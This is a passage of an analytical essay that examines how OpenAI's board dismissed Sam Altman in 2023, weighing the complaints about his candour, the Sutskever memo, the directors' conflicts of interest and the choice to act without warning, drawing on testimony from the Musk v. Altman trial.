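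Schizer's payment and the side that hired him are reasons for caution, though more about his view of OpenAI than about his general principle. Few specialists would dispute that a board may dismiss a chief executive who isn't advancing the mission. The facts he assumed are less certain, since OpenAI's side contested Musk's account and it wasn't Schizer's job to establish them. OpenAI's lawyer, Randall Jackson, pressed him on his ignorance of AI technology and on the charity's stake in the business, then worth about $200 billion. Schizer replied that he didn't need to understand AI to know what a nonprofit board is responsible for, which seems right. The size of the stake has no bearing on whether a chief executive has been honest with the board.

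ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Musk v. Altman* (2026), a preview of the trial, lists three professors for OpenAI. Daniel Hemel of New York University and Peter Frumkin of Oxford and the University of Pennsylvania were to cover nonprofits' dealings with businesses and hybrid structures, subjects with little connection to dismissing a chief executive. OpenAI had designated John Coates of Harvard to rebut evidence on governance.

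*OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (Drecksler, 2026) reported Schizer's analysis that a simple majority of the nonprofit board could dismiss the chief executive before the restructuring of October 2025. Dismissal now requires two-thirds of the business's non-employee directors. Drecksler's report is a short item in an e-commerce newsletter, but the old threshold matches the 2016 bylaws.

### What legality leaves open

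The rules required very little of the four directors beyond their signatures. They could remove Altman without cause, so if they acted in good faith, the removal could be valid even if the complaints against him were false. The bylaws did not entitle him to hear or answer those complaints, and they did not require the board to give staff its reasons or have the decision independently reviewed afterwards.

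Lawyers can tell a board how to carry out a dismissal, but the board needs other advisers to help it anticipate the consequences. Foley & Lardner thought it unclear in early 2024 whether the directors had consulted anyone, and recommended bankers and public relations advisers as well as lawyers. By the time of the trial, it was clear that the directors had taken legal advice, because witnesses blamed it for the outcome. Atkins (2026), in *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say*, cites outside experts who thought poor governance was the more likely cause.

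The bylaws also let any two directors call a special meeting on 48 hours' notice, and the notice had to state the date, time and place but not the purpose. The four could have invited Altman and Brockman without explanation, put the complaints to Altman, listened to his answers and then voted. They would probably have won the vote four to two. The notice might have made Altman suspicious and given him two days to find out the reason for the meeting, but this procedure would have removed the doubt about the paperwork and given him a hearing, however short, before the directors decided.

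## The complaints against Altman and how the board checked them

The directors did not need a cause to dismiss Altman, but they announced that they were doing so because he had not been consistently candid with the board. They gave the public no examples. Most of what outsiders know about their grounds comes from interviews Toner gave in 2024 and from sworn testimony by Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and Murati in *Musk v. Altman*. Toner told the jury in a video deposition that there was "no one single cause" but "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*, 2026).

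Altman denied under oath that he was dishonest. When Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, told him that all four witnesses had testified that Altman lied to, misled or deceived them, Altman replied that he did not know what they had said but did not agree, according to The Mendocino Voice.

The trial did not settle whether Altman had misled his board. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had remarked beforehand that the case was partly about whether jurors would believe the witnesses, the newsletter Sources reported. But OpenAI's lawyers also argued that Musk had sued too late, and jurors could side with OpenAI on that ground alone. They reached their verdict for the company within two hours, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

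Some of the complaints concerned what Altman told the directors, which they knew at first hand. Others concerned how he treated senior colleagues. The directors depended on other people's accounts of what happened inside the company, so they most needed to check those accounts.

### What Altman told the directors

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Toner said in 2024 that the board "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" (Hetzner, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, 2024), and she repeated this under oath (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). She must have meant the directors who did not work at OpenAI, since Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were also on the board. Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any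 semblance of board communication" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Zilis works for Musk and has four children with him, so she is not a neutral witness, but her account agrees with Toner's.

Altman replied in May 2024 that he disagreed with Toner's recollection. He said OpenAI had launched ChatGPT as a low-key research preview and that the model behind it had been available for months. OpenAI did not expect the product to become famous, so this is a fair answer to anyone who thinks he hid something momentous, but a weaker one to directors who thought their chief executive should tell them about product launches. The directors had known about the launch for almost a year when they dismissed him, so this complaint can't have been the deciding one.

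Altman also owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a $175 million fund that backs young AI companies. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, the directors were surprised to learn that he owned it personally and that OpenAI's investors would therefore get none of its profits. OpenAI called the arrangement temporary, and another manager took over the fund in 2024. Altman said he did not benefit from the fund, and if so, he had no financial interest in the ordinary sense. But OpenAI's rules limited how many directors could hold a stake and what they could vote on, and the board could not apply such rules to holdings it didn't know about. The directors could have checked this complaint more easily than any other by reading the fund's documents.

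Altman's record on disclosure was mixed, but he handled a conflict of interest over Helion as a director should. Zilis testified about a proposal that OpenAI buy energy from Helion, a nuclear fusion company that had not yet shown that its technology worked at scale. Altman and Brockman both had a financial interest in the company. Local News Matters (2026) reported that they disclosed it and did not vote, though the deal still struck Zilis as "super out of left field".

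The directors' most serious complaints about candour concerned safety. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board (DSB) to review potentially risky models before release. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Microsoft also tested GPT-4 in India without the DSB's approval, and Altman did not tell the directors.

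There are innocent explanations for both. Microsoft ran the Indian test, and Altman may have learned of it late. Toner herself testified that the DSB's procedures became "less slapdash" over time, which implies that they were fairly slapdash at the start, when someone could honestly have mistaken the status of an approval. But a chief executive should make sure that a safety review has taken place before telling the board that it has. Toner found the discrepancy by the end of her tenure without Sutskever's memo, so this part of the case did not depend on the memo.

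### The GPT-4 Turbo dispute

OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4, less than two weeks before the dismissal. The witnesses disagree about whether the DSB reviewed the model.

According to Toner, OpenAI released the model without a DSB review, and Altman told the directors that it did not need one. Murati testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had decided the model could skip the DSB. Asked whether Altman had told the truth, she answered "No". She had checked with Jason Kwon, then the general counsel, and found that Kwon's account did not match Altman's. According to AI Directory, an AI news summary site, she then made sure the model went through the DSB anyway.

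Murati ran the company's technology and says she dealt with the review herself, so she was better placed than Toner to know whether it happened. Both could be partly right if the review came late or covered only part of the release, but neither's testimony establishes that. Schizer's opinion on this point relied on Toner's account, the weaker of the two.

The difference would have mattered to a careful board. If OpenAI released a model without a required review, its safety procedures had failed. If the review took place because Murati insisted on it, the procedures had worked, and the remaining complaint was that Altman had misreported a lawyer's opinion. He could have done so deliberately or because he misunderstood Kwon. A short conversation with Kwon and a look at the DSB's records would have answered most of these questions.

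### The attempt to remove Toner

In October 2023 Toner co-wrote a paper on AI safety that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic. It mentioned criticism of OpenAI over "jailbreaks", tricks for getting round a model's safety rules. Altman asked to speak to her about the paper. She testified that he was concerned because the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, was investigating OpenAI.

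Altman had reason to be annoyed, since directors do not usually publish unflattering comparisons of their own company with a competitor. Sutskever also disapproved of the paper, though he voted with Toner a few weeks later. In his deposition on 1 October 2025, he called it "not far from obviously inappropriate" and said that at one point he had supported removing her or asking her to leave.

The directors objected to how Altman tried to remove Toner. Toner said he began lying to other directors to push her off the board. For example, McCauley testified that he had misrepresented to another director her own view on whether Toner should go, as *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reported.

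A false report about McCauley would have been useful to Altman because the 2016 bylaws required four of six votes to remove a director. If Brockman had sided with Altman and Sutskever had kept to his earlier view, Altman would have had three votes, and McCauley's would have been the fourth. There is no evidence that Altman was counting votes, and he may have hoped that Toner would resign. But a director who heard that McCauley had already made up her mind would have had good reason to think the matter was settled.

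A person familiar with Altman's thinking told The New Yorker in December 2023 that he had been ham-fisted in trying to get a director removed but had not tried to manipulate the board. In March 2024 he apologised publicly, saying he should have handled the matter with more grace, but he has not conceded that he lied.

The directors were better able to check this complaint than any other, because they could ask McCauley what she thought about Toner. It is still unclear whether Altman invented her view or misread something she had said, and only he could have helped settle that. Toner also said that the directors were "already talking pretty seriously" about dismissing him when this happened, so the episode probably confirmed their distrust rather than caused it.

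### What the executives reported

Murati testified that her criticism of Altman was "completely management related" and did not concern OpenAI's technology. She was asking him to lead with clarity and not undermine her. She worried that he would say one thing to one person "and completely the opposite to another". Asked whether he had been candid with her by the autumn of 2023, she answered "Not always", and she agreed that he had undermined her and set executives against one another (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*).

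McCauley spoke of "buckets of concerns", including what senior leaders were telling the board, and of "repeated crisis events" that she blamed on Altman's behaviour. According to The Mendocino Voice, the directors had also heard that others in the company were copying his dishonesty.

Some of these complaints may have a less damning explanation. Employees also described Altman as averse to conflict, and a manager who hates disappointing people may tell each of them what they want to hear. Colleagues who later compare what he told them will feel deceived whether or not he intended it. A board that suspects its chief executive of avoiding arguments might try coaching or a strong deputy before dismissing him. But it could hardly keep him if it believed he was lying deliberately, because it relies on his honesty to oversee the company.

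Sutskever's complaints did not always separate dishonesty from other faults. OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, asked him what the lie had been in an episode involving Jakub Pachocki, a senior researcher. Sutskever answered that Altman had told him and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. In another episode, Dario Amodei, a research leader who later co-founded Anthropic, wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman dismissed. Sutskever faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these conditions. He thought Altman should have refused outright, so this complaint was about failing to take a firm position rather than about dishonesty.

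### The Sutskever memo

Toner testified that a starting point for the removal was Sutskever's decision to confide in her. Sutskever said in his deposition that he had already considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year, but that it had not been feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. That became the case after several directors left in 2023.

After some discussions, the independent directors asked Sutskever for supporting screenshots. He thought the request most likely came from D'Angelo, though it might have come from all three. He produced a 52-page memo and opened it by accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and pitting them against one another. He sent it to the three independent directors using a form of disappearing email because he feared a leak.

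Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported Sutskever's trial testimony that he had collected evidence for the board for about a year. This is somewhat hard to reconcile with his deposition, in which he described writing a document at the directors' request and said that most of its screenshots, perhaps all, came from Murati. He may have noted incidents for a year and compiled them only in the autumn. If he did have a year, he had plenty of time to check them.

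In April 2026, The New Yorker described about 70 pages of material. The most likely explanation for the difference is that it also counted a separate, similar memo criticising Brockman, which Sutskever sent to the directors. His lawyers had not given that memo to Musk's side when he gave his deposition. It would be about 18 pages long, but this is an estimate because nobody has published it. For the complaints against Altman, 52 pages is the safer figure because Sutskever confirmed it under oath.

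Eddy took Sutskever through the memo and asked how he knew what he had written. For several of the allegations, his only source was Murati:

- He wrote that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman had led before OpenAI, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had told him this after a conversation with Brad Lightcap, an OpenAI executive. Sutskever did not ask Lightcap. Paul Graham, Y Combinator's co-founder, said in 2024 that it had not fired Altman but had asked him to choose between the two organisations.
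- He wrote that Altman had lied to Murati about Kwon's opinion of the GPT-4 Turbo review. He did not ask Kwon, and in 2025 he did not know whether the DSB had reviewed the model or whether Altman had wanted it to.
- He wrote that Altman had subtly retaliated against Murati after she gave him critical feedback. Diane Yoon had been present at meetings between the two. He did not ask Yoon.
- He included a damaging claim about how Brockman had left an earlier employer, and did not check it with Brockman.

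When Eddy asked why he had not spoken to these people, Sutskever said it had not occurred to him and that he "fully believed" what Murati had told him. In the memo, he had suggested that the directors talk to two OpenAI employees, Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, and had named another, Peter Welinder, as a witness. He did not know whether the directors had followed these suggestions. He knew of no conversation between any director and Welinder, and did not recall discussing with the other directors whether to interview the people he had named.

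Sutskever had reasons to disown the memo by then. He had regretted his part in the removal, still held a financial interest in OpenAI, and thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. But his admissions reflected badly on him, and he did not withdraw the accusations. He told Eddy that he had learned the importance of first-hand knowledge, and that second-hand knowledge was "an invitation for further investigation". He also called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience.

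Interviews could have taken place without Sutskever's knowledge, because the independent directors had discussions without him. Murati had also told other board members about her doubts, so they had more than a memo to rely on, but this did not give them a second witness to the events she had described to Sutskever. WilmerHale, which examined the removal for the new board, concluded that the old board had acted without a full inquiry.

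Murati was an awkward witness to depend on. She had records, but Field, in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*, judged that they "mostly confuse her own story". She had supplied much of the evidence for dismissing Altman, yet testified that she wanted him to remain chief executive. The directors could have learned how strong she thought the evidence was by asking her directly what they should do with it, though she might not have told them.

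In the directors' defence, a screenshot of a message Altman wrote is direct evidence of what he wrote, whoever passed it on. Kwon, Lightcap and Yoon all worked under Altman, so any of them might have warned him, and the directors believed a warning would end the attempt to remove him. But the directors could still have checked some claims. A director could have asked to see the DSB's records on GPT-4 Turbo without revealing much, since Toner had already been asking about safety reviews. A lawyer could have telephoned someone at Y Combinator. If the directors could not check a claim without alerting Altman, they could have given it little weight until someone had looked into it.

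### A pattern and a single act

Toner justified relying on a pattern by saying that Altman "could always come up with some kind of innocuous-sounding explanation" when directors raised a concern. A board that counts only incidents it can prove beyond doubt could never remove someone who misleads it often in small ways. Directors can reasonably find such explanations harder to believe as they accumulate.

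How strongly the incidents point to deception depends on whether they come from separate sources. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of five incidents is three times as likely if Altman habitually deceives people as it is if he is only careless. If the incidents come from separate sources, these ratios multiply, and together they favour deception by 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 243 to one. If all five come from one colleague, and there is a one in ten chance that she has misread him throughout, then no number of incidents from her can favour deception by much more than ten to one, because her misreading him would explain them all.

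A pattern of incidents lowers the proof a board needs for each one, but only if the sources are independent. It also matters who chose the incidents. Sutskever wanted Altman dismissed, and he testified that he included the screenshots to "paint a picture from a large number of small pieces of evidence". A colleague looking for contradictions could find some in almost any chief executive's messages over a year. Advocates at trials also choose evidence this way, but the other side can answer them.

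The directors' own experiences are stronger evidence. The three GPT-4 enhancements, the Indian test, the startup fund and the misreported conversation about Toner did not depend on Murati or the memo. They happened to different people over about a year, and in each case the directors could compare what Altman had told them, or failed to tell them, with what they later found out. Together they gave the four directors a reasonable basis for deciding that they could not rely on him. Unlike an accusation of fraud, that decision did not require proof that he had lied on any particular occasion.

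The directors had a weaker basis for believing that Altman had systematically deceived his executives, and they had not established what happened with GPT-4 Turbo. They read original documents and heard from more than one unhappy colleague, which meets part of the inquiry test. But nobody without a stake in the result checked the facts, and the memo's author knew of no interviews with the witnesses it named. On that evidence the inquiry was inadequate, though the directors may well have been right about his candour with them.

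### The directors' own interests

Each of the four directors had been subjected to the conduct they were judging, or believed they had been. Three also had other kinds of interests.

Toner had the most obvious conflict of interest, because Altman had just tried to get her off the board when she voted to dismiss him. The directors were already discussing his dismissal before he tried, which suggests that she was not acting to keep her seat, but her own account is the only public evidence of the timing. OpenAI's lawyer also pursued her link to Anthropic through Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's founder. Sutskever testified that on 18 November, the day after the removal, Toner told the other directors about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He did not know which side had approached the other. He recalled that Toner was the director who most supported the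 idea, and that the talks ended very quickly over practical obstacles that Anthropic raised.

This is poor evidence of a motive, though it looks bad. The proposal came when OpenAI had lost its chief executive and its staff were in revolt, and a charity's directors might reasonably look for an organization that could safely take over its work. No one has shown that Toner stood to gain from a merger, but she would still have been wise to leave any decision on it to the other directors.

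Sutskever accused Altman, served as a witness and voted on the removal, which could not have passed without his vote. He also had a personal grievance, since his memo listed him among the people Altman had undermined, in his case by setting Pachocki against him. He had a financial reason to vote against the removal, because a crisis could damage his stake in OpenAI, but he testified that he had not been worried about losing it.

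D'Angelo's conflict of interest over Poe, Quora's chat service, grew eleven days before the removal, when OpenAI announced GPTs, customised chatbots similar to those Poe already offered. Critics pointed to this at the time, but nobody has produced evidence that it influenced his vote, and dismissing Altman would probably not have helped Poe unless OpenAI then dropped GPTs. D'Angelo was the only one of the four to keep his seat in the settlement, which Altman's side would probably not have accepted if they had believed he was sabotaging a competitor.

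McCauley had the fewest outside interests, although Altman had allegedly misrepresented her. Asking conflicted members to stand aside could not have solved the problem, because Altman and Brockman plainly had a personal stake, and excluding Toner and Sutskever as well would have left only two directors to decide. An independent lawyer without a vote was the practical way to test the evidence, and the directors were already taking legal advice.

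### How far safety was the motive

According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that the removal resulted from a breakdown in trust between the board and Altman. It ruled out several other causes, namely worries about whether the products were safe and secure, how fast OpenAI was developing them, the state of its finances, and what it had told investors and customers. These findings contradicted what many people had supposed in the days after the removal, that the directors had panicked over a dangerous discovery or wanted to slow the company down.

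The directors' accounts agree with most of that. Toner denied in 2024 that a technological advance had frightened them, and no witness described a product that the directors wanted to stop. Under oath, she gave the grounds as Altman's lack of honesty and candour and his resistance to oversight. Murati said her complaints were about management. *OpenAI*, the blogger thezvi's commentary on Sutskever's deposition, attributes the removal to the two executives' complaints and Altman's lying to try to oust Toner.

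Safety was still relevant, though a quick reading of the WilmerHale summary might suggest otherwise. Toner testified that Altman had not given the board "candid and complete information about the safety risks" of OpenAI's products. The complaints about GPT-4, the Indian test and GPT-4 Turbo all concerned whether the directors could trust what he told them about safety reviews. McCauley doubted that the nonprofit board still had meaningful oversight of the business at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher".

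These statements are consistent if safety was the reason the directors cared so much about Altman's honesty, not a separate complaint. Nothing in the testimony suggests that they would have dismissed a candid chief executive who released the same products at the same speed. They might have tolerated an unreliable one for longer at a company with a harmless product. WilmerHale's finding is therefore accurate about what the directors objected to, but omits why two of them thought the objection was urgent.

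Both accounts are open to a little doubt. Toner and McCauley testified about two years after the events, and Musk's lawyers, who wanted to convince the jury that OpenAI had abandoned its mission, chose which parts of the testimony to play. OpenAI had an interest in telling customers and regulators that its products had not been the problem, and it released only a short summary of WilmerHale's findings.

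The directors may also have had different motives. Toner and McCauley linked their distrust of Altman to safety. Sutskever shared their fears about AI in general, but his memo was mostly about how Altman ran the company. D'Angelo has said the least in public about his reasons, though his vote was as necessary as the others'.

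## The decision to act without warning

The directors decided to dismiss Altman without first putting their complaints to him. They signed his dismissal on a Thursday and told him on the Friday. They also consulted almost nobody whose help they would need to run OpenAI without him. The directors made both choices deliberately and for a serious reason.

### Who knew, and when

The best source for the times of that day's events is a timeline Brockman posted on X. He had a grievance, but he posted the timeline that evening, and it fits the later testimony.

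- Early autumn: The directors began talking about removing Altman, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Altman Ouster Was Result of Drawn-Out Tensions* (2023). These talks came to include the three independent directors and Sutskever, but not Altman or Brockman.
- Thursday 16 November: The four directors signed a document that dismissed Altman and named Murati interim chief executive, as Field reported. Murati found out that night. Sutskever texted Altman to ask for a conversation at noon the next day.
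- Friday 17 November, noon: Altman joined a video call and found the whole board there except Brockman. Sutskever told him that he was out and that the news would be public very soon.
- 12:19 p.m.: Sutskever texted Brockman to ask for a quick call, and sent the link four minutes later. On the call, Brockman learned that Altman had gone and that he himself was losing his board seat but keeping his job.
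- Around the same time: OpenAI published the announcement on its website. Foley & Lardner's analysis gives Microsoft a few minutes' notice. Brockman believed that the other senior managers found out shortly afterwards.

It is unclear when Murati learned the directors' reasons for dismissing Altman. The blogger Zvi concluded in *OpenAI #12*, a commentary on Keach Hagey's Wall Street Journal reporting, that the directors asked her to take over without telling her the reasons. But in the early hours of Monday 20 November, when the directors were about to replace her, Murati texted Altman that they had "walked me through all the reasons". Both accounts can be true if she got the job on Thursday and the explanation over the weekend.

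### The call with Altman

Altman testified that the directors told him only that he had not been consistently candid, and that they would not explain why. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports that he said he had warned them that announcing his dismissal in a blog post would cause chaos. He called it "a terrible way to execute it", and they replied that it was too late to stop.

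Altman had an interest in making the call sound abrupt, but the document signed the day before supports his main point that the directors had already decided. The call therefore fails the hearing test, since nothing he said could have changed the result.

Brockman had no hearing either, although Sutskever had sent the directors a memo criticising him too. MacLellan (2023) reported in *OpenAI made 5 huge governance missteps* that Evan Epstein, who teaches corporate law at UC Law San Francisco, asked how the board could have been meeting at all if its chairman did not know. The directors wanted Brockman to stay on as president, but they seem not to have found out whether he would. He resigned that evening.

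Even if the directors had to surprise Altman, they could have heard him soon afterwards and told him that the decision was open to change. They spoke to him over the weekend, but mostly to negotiate his return. Bloomberg reported that during these talks Altman offered to apologise publicly for misrepresenting some directors' views while lobbying for Toner's removal. OpenAI's spokesperson said that Altman remembered the lobbying conversations differently. If Bloomberg's sources were right, he was ready to concede part of one of the directors' main complaints once he knew what it was. Had he conceded it earlier, the directors would have had either a reason to reconsider or a much stronger case for dismissing him.

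### Why the directors kept it secret

Sutskever said in his deposition that he had not sent his memo to Altman because, if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". Toner gave a similar reason for the secrecy in her 2024 interview on The TED AI Show, saying that at the first hint of a move against him, Altman would have done everything in his power to undermine the board before it could act. The directors therefore told almost nobody in advance except their lawyers.

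The same fear explains why Sutskever waited at least a year for a board majority that was not obviously friendly with Altman, and why he sent the memo by disappearing email. But when Musk's lawyer asked what a leak would have led to, he could only call it "a generalized concern".

There was good evidence for the fear itself. *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) excerpts a deposition in which Toner described an earlier incident. In April 2023, Altman emailed the board that D'Angelo should probably step down because his conflict of interest over Poe had grown too large. The directors had recently agreed that a conflict was unacceptable if a director was closely involved with a company training its own competing models, which D'Angelo's company was not doing. When Toner pointed this out, Brockman gave a different reason, that having a customer on the board caused communication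 problems inside OpenAI.

Toner persuaded Altman to raise the problem with D'Angelo before anyone discussed removing D'Angelo from the board. She later learned that Altman had never tried to solve it, and concluded that he and Brockman were "searching for an excuse" because D'Angelo had begun to supervise the company more actively. That is her interpretation, but six months later Altman tried to remove Toner too. He had therefore tried to push out two of the three independent directors within a year.

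The directors also had sources to protect. Bloomberg reported that staff with complaints approached them warily because they feared what would happen if Altman found out. In Zvi's summary of Hagey's account, Altman responded to Murati's criticism by bringing the head of human resources to their one-to-one meetings until she said she would not share her criticism with the board.

The four directors needed all of their votes for a majority of the six-member board. If Toner had left the board, the other three would still have had a majority of five, as long as nobody filled her seat. But if Sutskever had changed his mind, they would have lost their majority, and of the four he had the most to lose and the longest friendship with the people he was voting against.

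The evidence is mixed, because Altman sometimes gave way when the directors objected openly to something he wanted. Toner testified that Altman proposed giving several hundred thousand dollars to Will Hurd's presidential campaign while still expecting Hurd to return to the board. He dropped the idea after she, McCauley and D'Angelo told him it seemed very inappropriate. D'Angelo also kept his seat after Toner objected to removing him. But less was at stake for Altman in those arguments, and he would have fought much harder to keep his job.

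The directors' distrust of Altman was a second reason to skip the hearing. Toner told The TED AI Show that all four had concluded they "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us", as Hetzner reported. But a hearing could have been useful even if they didn't trust his answers, because several of the complaints were about checkable facts, such as what Jason Kwon had said about the GPT-4 Turbo review. Altman could have corrected a mistake, and if he had given an answer that the records contradicted, the directors would have had strong evidence against him.

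The bigger flaw in the argument for secrecy is that surprise could protect the vote but not the decision afterwards. If Altman was powerful enough inside OpenAI to defeat the board with a day's warning, he would still be that powerful once the board had announced his dismissal. He got his job back in five days despite having no warning, which suggests that the directors had judged his power about right but made a plan that dealt with it only until the announcement.

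### Leaving out the people they needed

Even if the directors were right to surprise Altman, that does not explain why they surprised everyone else. They had reason to keep a colleague or an investor uninformed only if that person might warn him while a warning could still stop the vote. Once all four had signed on Thursday, Altman could no longer stop the vote. He could have pressed them to reverse the decision, but he did that after the announcement anyway.

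The directors had from Thursday night until Friday noon to brief a few of the people who would have to run OpenAI without Altman. If one of those people had told him, the directors could have published their announcement early. That would have been untidy, but it would have done the directors much less harm than what followed.

The board's experience with Murati suggests that the risk of an executive warning Altman was manageable. She knew on Thursday night, but there is no sign that she warned him, and he testified that he was completely shocked on Friday. She was a special case, since she had supplied much of the evidence, but she is also the only executive known to have had advance notice.

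The directors did not get a commitment from Murati. They were counting on her support, according to Zvi, but Toner testified that Murati did not want to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision. Toner thought Murati did not understand that legitimising it was partly her job. Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow, Toner said, and "she didn't realize that she was the wind". Toner also complained that Murati showed no interest in telling her team how much her conversations with the directors had influenced the board.

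Some of this criticism is fair. Murati had worked closely with the staff for years and had more standing with them than any independent director. If she had told them on Friday that she shared the board's concerns, they might have waited to hear more. But she had never promised to do this, and Toner's complaint is about questions the directors should have asked before they signed. They needed to know whether Murati would take the job, defend the decision in front of the staff, and admit that she had contributed to it. If she had said no, they would have had to find someone else or wait.

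The directors had kept quiet about their reasons partly to protect Murati as a source. As Zvi pointed out, this cannot explain why they withheld those reasons from Murati herself. She later testified that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted", according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field's (2026) live coverage of the trial. Her complaint is a little awkward because she had supplied so many of the screenshots, but she was right about the process.

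Microsoft is a harder case. The directors had no duty to consult it, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had good reason to want Altman, in whom he had invested, to stay. If they had called Nadella on Wednesday, he might well have called Altman. On Friday, Microsoft said publicly that it "remains committed to Mira and their team", as Fortune (2023) reported. Companies issue such statements to calm their shareholders, so this one is weak evidence, but it suggests that Microsoft was at first inclined to work with a successor. If the directors had called Nadella on Friday morning, with Murati on the line, and given him a reason he could assess in confidence, Microsoft would have had some basis for keeping to that position, though it might not have been enough.

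The directors could not consult some 770 employees in secret, but they could have chosen a better moment to tell them. Jo-Ellen Pozner, who teaches management at Santa Clara University, told MacLellan that the Friday afternoon announcement gave employees no chance for conversations that might have reassured them. Employees instead spent the weekend talking to one another and to Altman.

The argument for secrecy excuses the board for not consulting most of the company in the weeks before the vote. It doesn't excuse the board's failure to secure an interim chief executive, or its failure to consult people in the hours after the signing.

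### What else the board could have done

The directors could have put Altman on paid leave, with Murati running the company, while an outside law firm investigated and reported by a set date. They could have prepared this as secretly as they prepared the dismissal, so the risk of a leak would have been about the same. Putting him on leave would have raised the same problem of notifying Brockman or first removing him from the board. But the directors could have reinstated Altman without disgrace if the evidence turned out to be weak, and the staff would have had a report to wait for.

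If the board had put Altman on leave during an investigation, he could still have called investors, and many employees would have seen the leave as a dismissal. The investigators might also have found too little to justify removing him, and the directors would then have had to work with a chief executive who knew they had tried to remove him. That would have been unpleasant, but it is a risk directors have to accept when they commission an investigation.

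A private ultimatum would have given Altman something closer to a real hearing. The four directors could have signed his dismissal without announcing it, then met him with specific demands, such as an outside review of what he had told them about safety, or new independent directors. If he refused or began calling investors, they could have announced the dismissal that afternoon. Giving the ultimatum without first signing the dismissal would have been reckless, because Altman would have needed to win over only one director to block his removal.

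Even with the signatures, the plan would have depended on Sutskever, who changed sides within three days under pressure. The D'Angelo episode also suggests the directors could not have relied on a promise from Altman to behave differently. They would have had to ask for changes they could verify, like the appointment of a named person to the board.

The directors had already tried to add board members in the ordinary way. They considered candidates including Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Ajeya Cotra, all known for their work on AI safety. Toner testified that Altman dragged his feet, generally suggested people with commercial start-up backgrounds, and contributed significantly to the deadlock. McCauley agreed that the failure to appoint new members was among the things that added to the directors' concerns.

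By November, though, the independent directors had Sutskever's vote, and four people who could agree to remove two directors could probably also have agreed to elect new ones. Recruiting directors is normal business, so the search need not have alarmed Altman. But if the four had elected directors against his wishes, he would have known at once that Sutskever had changed sides. Finding and electing them would also have taken weeks.

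The candidates also would not have supplied what the board most lacked. Laurie Yoler, an investor who has sat on more than 25 boards, told MacLellan that a board needs members with a range of experience to deal with matters such as big partners and staff disputes. Another safety researcher would have improved the directors' understanding of the technology, but not their ability to replace a popular chief executive. The directors might have done better to find an experienced chair and announce the appointment the day they removed Altman.

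The least risky option was to sound out a few executives without mentioning the plan. Boards routinely ask who would take over if the chief executive left, so a director could have asked how the staff would react to a departure without revealing the plan. The answers would have been less frank than if the executives had known what was planned, but the risk would have been small.

Anyone the directors told about their plan to remove Altman might have warned him. If each person had even a 5% chance of doing so, telling two people would have carried a risk of about 10%, and telling ten about 40%. The directors were right not to consult the whole leadership team before the vote, but they could have accepted the risk of consulting two or three people, chosen because OpenAI could not run without them.

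None of these options was certain to work. OpenAI later stressed that its senior leaders had unanimously asked for Altman's return, so the directors might have faced most of the same opposition whatever they did. But if they had consulted senior leaders first and found that none would support the removal, they could still have put Altman on leave, given him an ultimatum or taken more time.

### A rushed decision after a year of waiting

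OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, asked Sutskever in his deposition whether the process before the removal had been correct. He did not answer directly, but said the one thing he could say was that "the process was rushed". He thought this was because the board, which included him as one of the four directors who removed Altman, was inexperienced in "board matters".

Sutskever's statement that the board rushed sounds odd, since he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and the directors' own talks had gone on for weeks. He did not say which part they had rushed, but it can hardly have been deciding whether they distrusted Altman. They seem to have rushed the work that should have followed, such as checking the memo, securing a successor, and preparing for the reaction.

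Inexperience is only part of the explanation. D'Angelo had run Quora for 14 years, and the directors had lawyers. They also had a sensible reason to hurry, because they had held a majority only since the summer and could have lost it if two directors friendly to Altman had joined. The need for secrecy added to the pressure, since each extra week gave Altman another chance to find out, and it kept the directors from asking many people for help.

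The directors also misjudged the staff. Eddy read Sutskever a passage from Hagey's article, which reported that he had expected OpenAI's employees to cheer. Sutskever said he had not expected them to cheer, but had not expected them to "feel strongly either way". Bloomberg's sources gave a slightly different account, saying the directors had not anticipated how quickly so many employees would rally to Altman.

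Sutskever's forecast mattered because he was the only one of the four who worked at OpenAI. He testified that he had not interacted often with Toner or McCauley in 2023. He said he saw McCauley at the offices about as often as there were board meetings, and he did not think Toner attended every meeting in person. Directors who visit that rarely have to rely on someone inside the company to know what the staff think. But Sutskever may no longer have been a reliable source, since OpenAI had reduced his responsibilities in October after friction with Altman and Brockman.

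The directors could have asked Bob McGrew or Nick Ryder how OpenAI's researchers would take the news. Ilya Sutskever's memo had suggested that they talk to these two employees.

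## What the board said and what it withheld

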